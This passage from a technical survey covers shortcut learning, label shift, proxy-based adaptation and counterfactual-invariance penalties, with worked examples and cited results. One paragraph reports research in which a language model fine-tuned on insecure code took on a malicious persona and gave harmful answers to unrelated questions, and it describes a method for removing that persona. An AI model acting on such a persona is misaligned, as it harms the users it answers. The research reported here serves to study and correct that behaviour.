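The probability in the fourth column is above one half exactly when V = 1, so the model's predicted label depends only on V, even though its input includes S without error. Its accuracy is the average of 0.87, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.87, which is 77%. If V comes to equal U only 5% of the time, accuracy falls to 23%. Predicting from S alone would give 60% accuracy.

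| Example | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after V reverses | Accuracy from S alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-caused | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Confounder acts through S, S read perfectly | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Confounder acts through S, S read correctly 80% of the time | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| Confounder acts on the label directly | 77% | 23% | 60% |

More data or a better encoder (the part of the model that computes the representation) can therefore fix the problem only when the confounder acts through S and the input contains enough information to recover S. A badly blurred image may not contain enough. In the label-caused and direct examples, better training brings the model closer to P(Y | X), which itself depends on V.

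The arrows do not decide the matter alone, because the amount of noise counts as well. If S determined the label exactly in the label-caused example, V would be redundant there too. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive the trade-off for a linear model that predicts a numerical label. Let a be the variance of the noise between S and Y, and b the variance of the noise between Y and V. The best predictor then divides its weight as follows:

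- weight on S = b / (a + b)
- weight on V = a / (a + b)

V gets three quarters of the weight when a = 3 and b = 1, and none when a = 0. Their theorems also cover the case where the label causes both S and V, as in handwriting.

The same paper examines how much of S survives in the representation. Suppose we keep the trained representation but refit the last layer on data where V no longer predicts anything. If a is smaller than b, long enough training guarantees a squared error at most 1 + a/b times the best possible, so at most 25% above it when a is a quarter of b. If a is much larger than b, the error can be far above the best possible. In an image experiment, ordinary training then made a pretrained network's features worse for this purpose than they were at the start.

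A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resembles the label-caused example. A shape feature predicted the label with about 85% accuracy, and a colour feature agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in testing. As p rose to 0.98, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model rose towards 99% on the training distribution and fell to 14% on the test distribution. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. A model that used only colour would have scored 2% on the test distribution, so the trained model still used shape somewhat.

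### Why networks use a redundant feature

These calculations assume that training reaches P(Y | X). In practice, networks train for a limited time on limited data, and they often rely on V even when S determines the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the causes in deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, S determines the label and has the same distribution everywhere. V takes only two values and is independent of S given the label, and the model receives S and V as separate inputs.

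Their analysis uses an example's margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means a more confident prediction. If some linear model can classify every training example correctly, log loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method for reducing the loss, then slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

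In the simplest easy task, S always equals the label and V usually does. The max-margin classifier gives V no weight, however strong its correlation with the label, so something about real data must explain why trained classifiers rely on V. Nagarajan and colleagues point to the larger weights needed to separate more images. They suspect the weights grow because larger samples contain more hard cases, but they take this growth as an observation.

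Consider a set of cows and camels in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape needs weights large enough to separate all the images. A classifier that also uses the background can handle the majority cheaply, and needs shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for this minority, divided by the size needed for the whole data set. When V takes the values +1 and −1, the weight on V satisfies

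1 − 2√r ≤ weight on V ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight on V is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves the output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If r is 0.9, the weight on V is at most 0.11. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes a geometric skew.

A second cause, called a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence on the weights, so if V agrees with the label with probability p, the first update raises V's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later updates undo this increase, but they shrink as the loss falls, so V's influence relative to S declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, this relative influence would take from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 to halve.

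To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a data set in which V did not correlate with the label. They then duplicated the examples where V matched the label until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies leave the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on V, both for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

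Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study another task where S determines the label and V is label-caused. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was S, which equalled the label. Another was V, which agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when V agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It did no better after 50,000 passes through the data, although its training loss was close to zero.

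The failure comes from the preference for small weights. Because V is ten times as large as S, a weight of 0.1 on V moves the output as much as a weight of 1 on S. V does not match the label in a tenth of the training examples, but the model can memorize those from their noise inputs, which does not help on new data. The model was right on about 90% of new examples where V matched the label and about 30% of those where V did not match. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier can fail this way even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. The proof requires V to be large enough and its exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the data.

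If the preference for large margins causes the problem, limiting margins should reduce it. Puli and colleagues show that, when the examples outnumber the inputs, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must rely on S alone. They then tested losses that discourage large margins, measuring worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and V the model handles worst. On Waterbirds, a data set of waterbirds and landbirds mostly against matching backgrounds, penalizing the square of the output raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5%. On CelebA, where the model predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond and gender is the non-causal factor, it rose from 72.8% to 81.4%.

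The gains support the explanation, though the worst groups still had error rates of almost 20%. The gains also come from tasks where the label can largely be predicted from S. In the worked examples where V adds information to S, the ideal predictor uses V, and correcting this bias of gradient descent would not change that.

### Features that are easier to extract

The factor of ten in that experiment is one way to make a feature easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). The researchers generated data from two latent factors and varied both properties. They also calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on V and counted only reliance beyond that amount as bias.

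When S and V each predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. With V amplified 64 times relative to S, they were biased towards V even when it predicted the label only 85% of the time. The bias grew with the depth of the network. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images of a square and a circle, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. This may explain why image models rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

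Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' linear experiment. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained no random noise. A linear model that followed V could not memorize the exceptions, so following V helped it less.

Availability is harder to separate from predictivity outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of V rises with V's correlation with the label. When the data contained two non-causal features, the measure also missed the one the network learned later.

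Ease of extraction also affects the order in which a network learns features. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, of two features, the one with less noise relative to its signal dominates the output early in training, even if the other predicts the label better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process further, for a network with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, V, agrees with the label in nearly every example, so the network can use it without combining inputs.

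V's weight grows exponentially at first. Once it is large, the network classifies most examples with a comfortable margin, so they contribute little to further updates, and learning of S nearly stops. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where V matches the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn S if V were absent. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When they remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns S but keeps V in a separate set of neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also finds separate sets of neurons, and reports that simpler and more strongly correlated non-causal features delay the learning of S for longer.

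The settings of the training algorithm also matter. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise links large learning rates to less reliance on V, in tasks where S fully determines the label.

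*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that randomness in training affects which features a model learns. In its model, updates computed from the whole data set favour shortcuts, while updates computed from small random batches favour core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also assume random batches, yet in their proof the trained model favours V. Both results can hold, because the first describes where training settles in the long run and the second covers a limited training time with almost no exceptions to learn from. Training on random batches therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid relying on V.

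The reliance on V is also spread across a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the layers nearest the input contribute mostly by encoding V, and the deeper layers mostly by losing information about S. Refitting only the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded.

### Larger networks

A larger network can usually extract S more accurately, so the worked examples suggest that size should help when V is redundant and may hurt when it is not. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) tested networks of different sizes on synthetic data where the label causes V, and the label and V together produce the input. They mixed ordinary examples with examples where they set V independently of the label, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second kind.

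In the easy tasks, a straight line separated the two labels. Ordinary training used V only when about 99% of the examples were ordinary, and changes to the geometry reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This is a much milder failure than the max-margin theory might suggest. In the difficult tasks, the input still determined the label, but only through a complicated boundary, and larger networks relied on V less. In the "impossible" tasks, the labels overlapped, so any boundary based on S would make some errors. Larger networks relied on V more in these tasks, especially when few examples broke the correlation.

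This reversal fits the conditional independence criterion. In the difficult tasks, V adds nothing for a network that reads S perfectly, and larger networks come closer to doing so. In the impossible tasks, V does add information during training, and larger networks exploit it better. The experiments used small networks and two-dimensional inputs, so they illustrate the pattern but don't establish it for large models.

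### Large pretrained models

Many models now learn from broad web data before anyone applies them to a particular task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further. The tests included CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a city or country car pasted onto a background beside another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The car alone determines the label, so the background and the other object are redundant given S.

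The table gives the rank correlation of model size and of data size with performance. A value of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

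General accuracy predicted robustness poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average. But the comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses, so this is weak evidence that size reduces robustness. Data quality mattered more. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the models, although comparisons that held the architecture fixed also tended to favour filtered data.

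Chatbots that accept images have shown the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) selected 124 errors made by GPT-4o that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For instance, a model might answer that it is raining in a sunny scene because the scene contains an umbrella. For each error, they generated ten new images with the feature and ten without it, and kept the error only if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the feature present.

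Fifteen models from early 2025 or before scored between 23% and 51% on the new images with the misleading feature, where guessing would score about 41%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The selection makes this gap larger than it would be for a random sample of misleading features, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The results show that broad pretraining did not remove the problem, but they do not measure how common it is.

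Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original 124 questions from 16% to 42%. Further training on the generated images raised one smaller model's score to 78% on types of misleading feature it had not trained on, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model had used the same features to answer ordinary questions correctly.

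Fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on a smaller data set, can also introduce a new confounded feature. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a confounder, the intent of the people who made the data set (U), which determined both the coding task (S) and the malicious persona that every example conveyed (V). Since the task and the persona always occurred together, more data from the same source could not have separated them.

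Betley and colleagues had also run a version in which the same insecure code served an educational purpose, and the model did not give the harmful answers. Since only the intent changed, this is evidence that the model had learned the persona from how the examples were framed and not from the code itself.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then tried to block the persona without labelling it. They fine-tuned a model once, found the main direction in which its weights changed, and repeated the fine-tuning from the start with that direction removed from every update. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated the harmful answers and preserved 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold. The method depends on the persona changing the weights more consistently than the task does.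 If the task had the stronger effect, the procedure could remove part of what the model was supposed to learn.

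## Deciding whether to drop, keep or adjust a non-causal feature

Doctors rightly use coughing to diagnose pneumonia, even though it doesn't cause the disease, because pneumonia produces a cough in most places and years. A feature can therefore predict a label reliably without causing it. Advice on clinical prediction models is divided on whether to use such features. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that selects only causes of the outcome and another that also includes its effects. The second approach uses the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once all of these are known, no other variable in the causal graph adds information about the outcome.

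The argument for using only causal features is about the worst case. Suppose the data record every direct cause of Y, and environments can differ in any way except in how those causes produce Y. A predictor that uses only those causes then works equally well in every environment, while the correlation between Y and any other feature could reverse.

Using only the label's causes does not work when the input contains only its effects. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that such a predictor has nothing to use and must give every case the same answer. In their graph, S ← Y ← U → V, the label Y causes the core factor S, and a confounder U links Y to another factor, V. Their solution is to let only the distribution of U differ between environments. P(S | Y) then stays fixed, so S is safe to use for prediction even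 though it is an effect. If the label distribution is also the same in every environment, the best predictor that ignores V in one environment is the best such predictor in all of them.

Their method, ACTIR, tries to separate S from V without any record of V. It learns two functions of the input, g(X), which should depend only on S, and h(X), which should depend only on V. The prediction in environment e, in log-odds, is

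f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X).

All environments share the functions g and h, but each has its own weights M_e. The method trains g to predict well alone and f_e to predict well in its own environment. It also penalizes any linear association between g(X) and h(X) among examples with the same label, because the graph implies S ⊥ V | Y. A zero penalty does not prove that g has excluded V, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

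In one simulation, S agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. V agreed with it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Test accuracy was 10% for ordinary training and 75% for ACTIR's g. Jiang and Veitch then refitted the last layer on ten labelled test examples, which raised ACTIR's accuracy to 89%, close to the maximum of 90%. IRM also scored 75% before refitting but gained nothing from it. The simulation generated V directly from the label Y, with an error rate that varied by environment, so ACTIR can work without a confounder, but it assumes S ⊥ V | Y. When S also influenced the part of the input that carried V, ACTIR scored 44% and IRM 70%.

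### What the choice depends on

The decision depends on how V and Y are related where the model will be used, and on what data are available from there.

| Relation between V and Y in the new place | Choice |
|---|---|
| P(V \| Y) is the same as in training | Keep V, and correct for any change in how common the labels are |
| P(V \| Y) differs, but data from the new place can reveal how | Keep V and re-estimate its contribution |
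| P(V \| Y) may differ, and nothing from the new place can reveal how | Drop V |

The causal structure suggests which row applies but doesn't determine it. A label-caused feature can become unreliable, as chest tubes do in an emergency department, and a confounded feature stays reliable if a model serves the same hospitals in the same proportions.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) contains a good example of a feature to drop. A model that seemed to predict which hospital patients would suffer an injury got its accuracy from differences in which measurements were missing for injured and uninjured patients. There is no reason to expect the same differences at another hospital.

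Dropping V can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier label-caused example, the ordinarily trained model always predicts the label that V indicates, which is correct 90% of the time in training. It is more accurate than a model that uses S alone as long as that rate stays above 75%, so a moderate change, such as from 90% to 80%, would not justify dropping V. If the correlation could reverse and an error would have serious consequences, dropping V is safer. One way to do this is to add a training penalty that removes V from the model's representation.

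### Correcting for a change in label frequencies

Let P stand for probabilities in training and Q for probabilities in the new place. Under label shift, Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Bayes' rule gives

Q(y | x) = P(x | y) · Q(y) / Q(x), where P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y).

Substituting the second expression into the first, and dropping the factors that are the same for every label, leaves

Q(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · Q(y) / P(y).

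We multiply the model's probability for each label by the ratio of that label's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and that 80% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others have a cough. The odds of pneumonia given a cough are then 0.08/0.09, or 0.89, which is a probability of 47%. During an outbreak, 40% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds before we know about the cough rise from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of 6. Multiplying the odds given a cough by the same factor raises them to 5.33, a probability of 84%. Without this correction, the model would predict that a coughing patient probably does not have pneumonia.

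The correction requires the new frequency Q(y), which nobody has recorded. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from unlabelled data. Under label shift, a fixed classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate as before. Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia for everyone with a cough, and does so for 38% of patients in the outbreak. If π is the true share with pneumonia, then

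0.38 = 0.80 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π),

so π = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40. With more than two labels there is one such equation for each predicted label, and the unknowns are the ratios Q(y) / P(y). The coefficients form the classifier's confusion matrix, which holds the frequency of each combination of predicted and true label. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator since 1966.

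The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, which here means that it predicts pneumonia at different rates for patients with and without the disease. Every label that occurs in the new place must also occur in the training data. A weak classifier makes the estimate noisier. With rates of 80% and 10%, we divide any sampling error in the 38% by 0.70. With rates of 55% and 45%, we would divide it by 0.10, which multiplies the error by ten. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix approaches zero.

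### When the confounder changes instead

The same procedure can do harm if a confounder's prevalence has changed. In the earlier coin example, Y and V are both imperfect copies of U and match each other 90% of the time. A model trained on those data gives Y = 1 a probability of 10% when V = 0.

Suppose the share with U = 1 rises from 50% to 90%. The shares with Y = 1 and with V = 1 both rise to 85.8%. Someone who assumed label shift would estimate the share with Y = 1 as (0.858 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 94.7%. The correction would raise the probability of Y = 1 when V = 0 from 10% to 67%, but the true value is 35%. The corrected model predicts Y = 1 for everyone and is right 85.8% of the time, while the uncorrected model, which follows V, is still right 90% of the time.

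Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the right adjustment for this case. P(Y | x, u) stays the same for each value u of the confounder, so we need to reweight the confounder's values and not the labels:

Q(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) · P(u | x) · Q(u) / P(u).

If the training data record U, we can estimate Q(u) / P(u) from unlabelled data the same way we estimate the label frequencies. In the example, V = 1 in 85.8% of the new cases, which implies that U = 1 in 90% of them. The formula then gives the correct 35%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that this method can help when people record a sensitive characteristic during training but cannot use it afterwards.

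They tested several corrections on simulated data in which the share with U = 1 rose from 10% to 90%:

| Method | AUC after the change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 0.686 |
| Label-shift correction with the true label frequencies | 0.685 |
| Label-shift correction with estimated frequencies | 0.679 |
| Adjustment for an unrecorded U, using proxies | 0.813 |
| Adjustment for a recorded U | 0.917 |
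| Training on labelled data from the new environment | 0.919 |

Even the true label frequencies did not help.

### Adapting through proxies

When nobody has recorded U, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two other variables from the training data, a proxy W and a concept C. W is a noisy indicator of U, and C carries all of the direct influence of the input X on the label. For instance, X might be a patient's raw health record, C a physician's summary of it, U the patient's income, and W the region where the patient lives.

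The observed frequencies of X, W and Y are mixtures over the hidden values of U. Once U and C are known, W and X carry no further information about each other or about Y, so an eigendecomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent components, can recover P(W | U). Solving linear equations then gives the other probabilities in the formula. The procedure doesn't identify which value of U is which, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over all of them. The method needs only unlabelled inputs from the new environment.

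The procedure requires strong assumptions. W must depend only on U, and the input must affect the label only through C. U can have no more values than W or X, and every value of U in the new environment must also occur in training. The independence assumptions generally can't be tested because U is hidden. The 0.813 in the table came from a neural network that approximates the procedure. A direct version of the eigendecomposition did worse than no correction when the proxy was very noisy.

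*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't estimate the distribution of the confounder U. The method looks for a "bridge function" of the proxy whose average equals the average label for any mix of confounder values. One version uses several training environments instead of a concept.

To illustrate the method, we can extend the example with a proxy W that copies U 80% of the time, and consider only cases with V = 0. The method has no access to the second column of this table.

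| Environment | Share with U = 1 among all cases | Share with W = 1 when V = 0 | Share with Y = 1 when V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Training B | 70% | 26.9% | 15.6% |
| New | 90% | 40.0% | to be predicted |

Within each row, the last two shares are averages over the same mix of U = 0 and U = 1, so they move along a straight line when the mix changes. In the training environments, the label's share rises by 1.49 points for each one-point rise in the proxy's share. Extending the line to a proxy share of 40.0% correctly predicts that about 35% of the new cases with V = 0 have Y = 1.

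This version needs at least as many training environments as U has values, and W must have at least as many values as U. If U is continuous, no finite number of environments is guaranteed to be enough. Sampling error is also a problem when the training environments resemble each other. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the 15.6% figure would move the prediction by 4.5 points.

The version with a concept allows U to be continuous and needs only one training environment, but it requires recording W and C in the new environment as well. The method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs neither W nor C in the new environment.

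Tsai and colleagues tried both versions on chest X-rays, with "no finding" as the label and the patient's age as the proxy. They resampled the data to change the label's relation to patients' sex. With the radiology report as the concept, the method recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on the new environment. But the label came from the same report, so a hospital that had the reports could have labelled its images directly. The version with two training environments instead of a concept did no better than similar models without adaptation. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two environments may have been too few, or too similar, for the amount of noise.

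Other work does not look for a single relation that holds everywhere. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates environments in which Y rises with the input within each environment but falls with it in the pooled data, because a hidden confounder differs between environments. Ordinary regression and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as the mean, to the regression corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further. The paper also describes a method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate predictor for each value of the hidden confounder. This method needs discrete proxies and training data that include every confounder value that occurs later.

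### Using stable features to recalibrate unstable ones

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that a model can relearn the meaning of V in a new environment without labels or proxies, if it has a stable feature to learn from. Suppose S agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere and V agrees with it only 10% of the time in the new environment, with both labels equally common. We can treat S as a provisional label. Among new cases with V = 1, 30% have S = 1. If p is the share of these cases that truly have Y = 1, then

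0.30 = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · (1 − p),

so p = 0.10. The unlabelled data reveal that V has reversed, and a model that uses this information is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for S alone.

In general, let Ŷ be a provisional label that depends only on S, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be its accuracies on cases with Y = 0 and Y = 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | V) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | V) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The method combines the two features by adding the label's log-odds given S to its log-odds given V, then subtracting its log-odds given neither feature. With enough unlabelled data, even a stable feature that predicts the label only slightly better than chance is sufficient.

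The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that P(Y | S) is the same in the new environment, which would not hold for a label-caused S if the labels had become more or less common. The second is that S and V are independent given the label, which depends on the causal structure. It holds when the label causes V (S → Y → V) and in Jiang and Veitch's graph. In the X-ray graph, V ← U → S → Y, the confounder U affects both S and V, so they remain dependent given the label. If the confounder acts on the label (V ← U → Y ← S), then Y is a collider, and conditioning on it makes S and V dependent.

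On a version of Colored MNIST where digit shape predicts the label 75% of the time, the method scored 70.6% without adaptation and 88.1% with it. A model trained on labelled test data scored 89.9%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, adaptation added two or three percentage points in each style. It is unclear why adaptation also worked in a simulation that violated the independence assumption.

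On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that all the methods it compared did about equally well once properly tuned. This casts some doubt on an earlier result by Jiang and Veitch, whose method scored 77.7% on the same data, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training.

### Whether causal predictors transfer better in practice

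Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) tested the causes-only rule on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, income and voting. Each task had separate environments for training and testing. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their relation to the label. When the label was diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal and high blood pressure as anti-causal. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight.

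In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, within statistical error. Their accuracy also fell no further in the new environments than that of the other models. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone predicted no better than a constant guess, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment every time. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

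The result is partly due to how little information the strictly causal features contained. For deaths in hospital, only 5 of the 7,491 features were strictly causal. In seven tasks, models restricted to such features mostly predicted the more common label. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on some of the same data sets with a standard tree-based model. Its average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Most of the loss therefore came from the narrow selection. The wider selection lowered accuracy only slightly, but it did not improve robustness.

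Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the features classed as causal were often the unstable ones. In three tasks where causal features had done especially badly, several of them, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had relations to the label that changed greatly between environments, while those of many non-causal features hardly changed. They infer that some features were wrongly classed as causal or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their simulation, a model using all features beat one using only the single causal feature when the other features' relations to the label stayed fixed, but did worse when those relations reversed.

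This explains the result but does not justify the rule. Nastl and Hardt already accepted that the theory is sound and that its assumptions probably fail in such data. Someone choosing features has the same problem, because even careful experts may be unable to list every cause of a label.

Reddy and colleagues argue that extra features help because they act as proxies for unrecorded confounders, such as state economic policies that affect both household income and who receives food stamps. As evidence, they show that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all differ between environments in eight data sets. A shifting confounder would produce this pattern, but so would a label-caused feature if its mechanism and the label frequencies had both changed.

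If labelled data from several environments are available, it helps to measure how much each feature's relation to the label varies between them before deciding what to drop. Machlanski and colleagues caution that a non-causal relation can be stable across every environment in a study and still fail in a new one.

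## Choosing a constraint when the non-causal factor is recorded

If a data set records the non-causal factor V, a training penalty can discourage a model from using it. The penalty should remove information about V without removing information about the core factor S. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that which penalty does this depends on the causal structure.

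They start from an informal check called a stress test. An analyst changes something in the input that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, and sees whether the predicted sentiment changes. To make this precise, let X(v) be the input that would have existed if V had been v and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to V if, for all values v and v′,

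f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)),

except in cases that have probability zero. Each real input comes with only one value of V, so nobody can check this condition directly in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show and that ordinary data can reveal.

### The independence that each structure implies

The derivation divides the input into three parts by their causal relations, without specifying what each part means:

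- X_S, the part that V does not affect
- X_V, the part that V affects but that has no direct causal link to Y
- X_SV, the part that V affects and that also has a causal link to Y

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X_S. If it is, any independence between X_S and V also holds between its prediction and V.

Predicting a film's star rating (Y) from a review's text is an anti-causal task, here with the film's genre as V. The arrows are Y → X_S, V → X_V and Y → X_SV ← V. Genre and rating may also correlate because fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do. Every path from X_S to V starts with X_S ← Y, so conditioning on Y closes them all. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ V | Y.

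Now suppose the input causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful (Y), and V is the review's sentiment. The arrows are X_S → Y and V → X_SV → Y. Product type (U) may confound V and Y, if book buyers write more positive reviews and also mark reviews as helpful more often. Y is a collider on every path from X_S to V, such as X_S → Y ← U → V, so these paths are closed unless we condition on Y. An invariant predictor must satisfy f(X) ⊥ V, but it generally will not satisfy f(X) ⊥ V | Y.

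Selection changes the result for data in which the input causes the label. If inclusion in the data depends on both V and Y, the path X_S → Y → inclusion ← V is open, and conditioning on Y closes it. But conditioning on Y also opens the path X_S → Y ← X_SV ← V. The independence f(X) ⊥ V | Y therefore requires that V and Y are not also confounded and that their association is "purely spurious", which means that Y ⊥ X | X_S, V. Once X_S and V are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

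Reading paths in the same way gives the independence for a label-caused V and for the two routes from a confounder to the label:

| Structure | What a predictor that uses only S satisfies |
|---|---|
| V is label-caused (S → Y → V or S ← Y → V) | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |
| V is confounded with Y, and Y causes S (S ← Y ← U → V) | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |
| The confounder acts on the label directly (S → Y ← U → V) | f(X) ⊥ V |
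| The confounder acts through S (V ← U → S → Y) | Neither, in general |

The last row is the X-ray graph, which Veitch and colleagues exclude by assuming that X_S and V have no common cause of their own. They name this assumption as their main limitation. In the earlier example of this graph, V equals S 90% of the time and Y equals S 75% of the time. S is 1 in 90% of the cases with V = 1 and 10% of those with V = 0. Among cases with Y = 1, these shares are 96% for V = 1 and 25% for V = 0. Enforcing either independence would therefore make the model discard information about S. The conditional version would fit only if the label recorded S without error.

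These independences also appear in fairness research, where V is a characteristic such as sex. There, f(X) ⊥ V is called demographic parity, and f(X) ⊥ V | Y is called equalized odds.

### The penalties and why they conflict

To turn an independence into a penalty, we need a measure of how much the predictions differ between values of V. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q, it is

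MMD(P, Q) = max over g in G of | E_P[g] − E_Q[g] |,

where G is a set of smooth functions of limited size and E_P[g] is the average of g under P. If the distributions are the same, every function has the same average under both and the MMD is zero. If they differ, and G is rich enough, some function has different averages and the MMD is positive. When V and Y each take the values 0 and 1, the two penalties are:

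- marginal: MMD(P(f(X) | V = 0), P(f(X) | V = 1))
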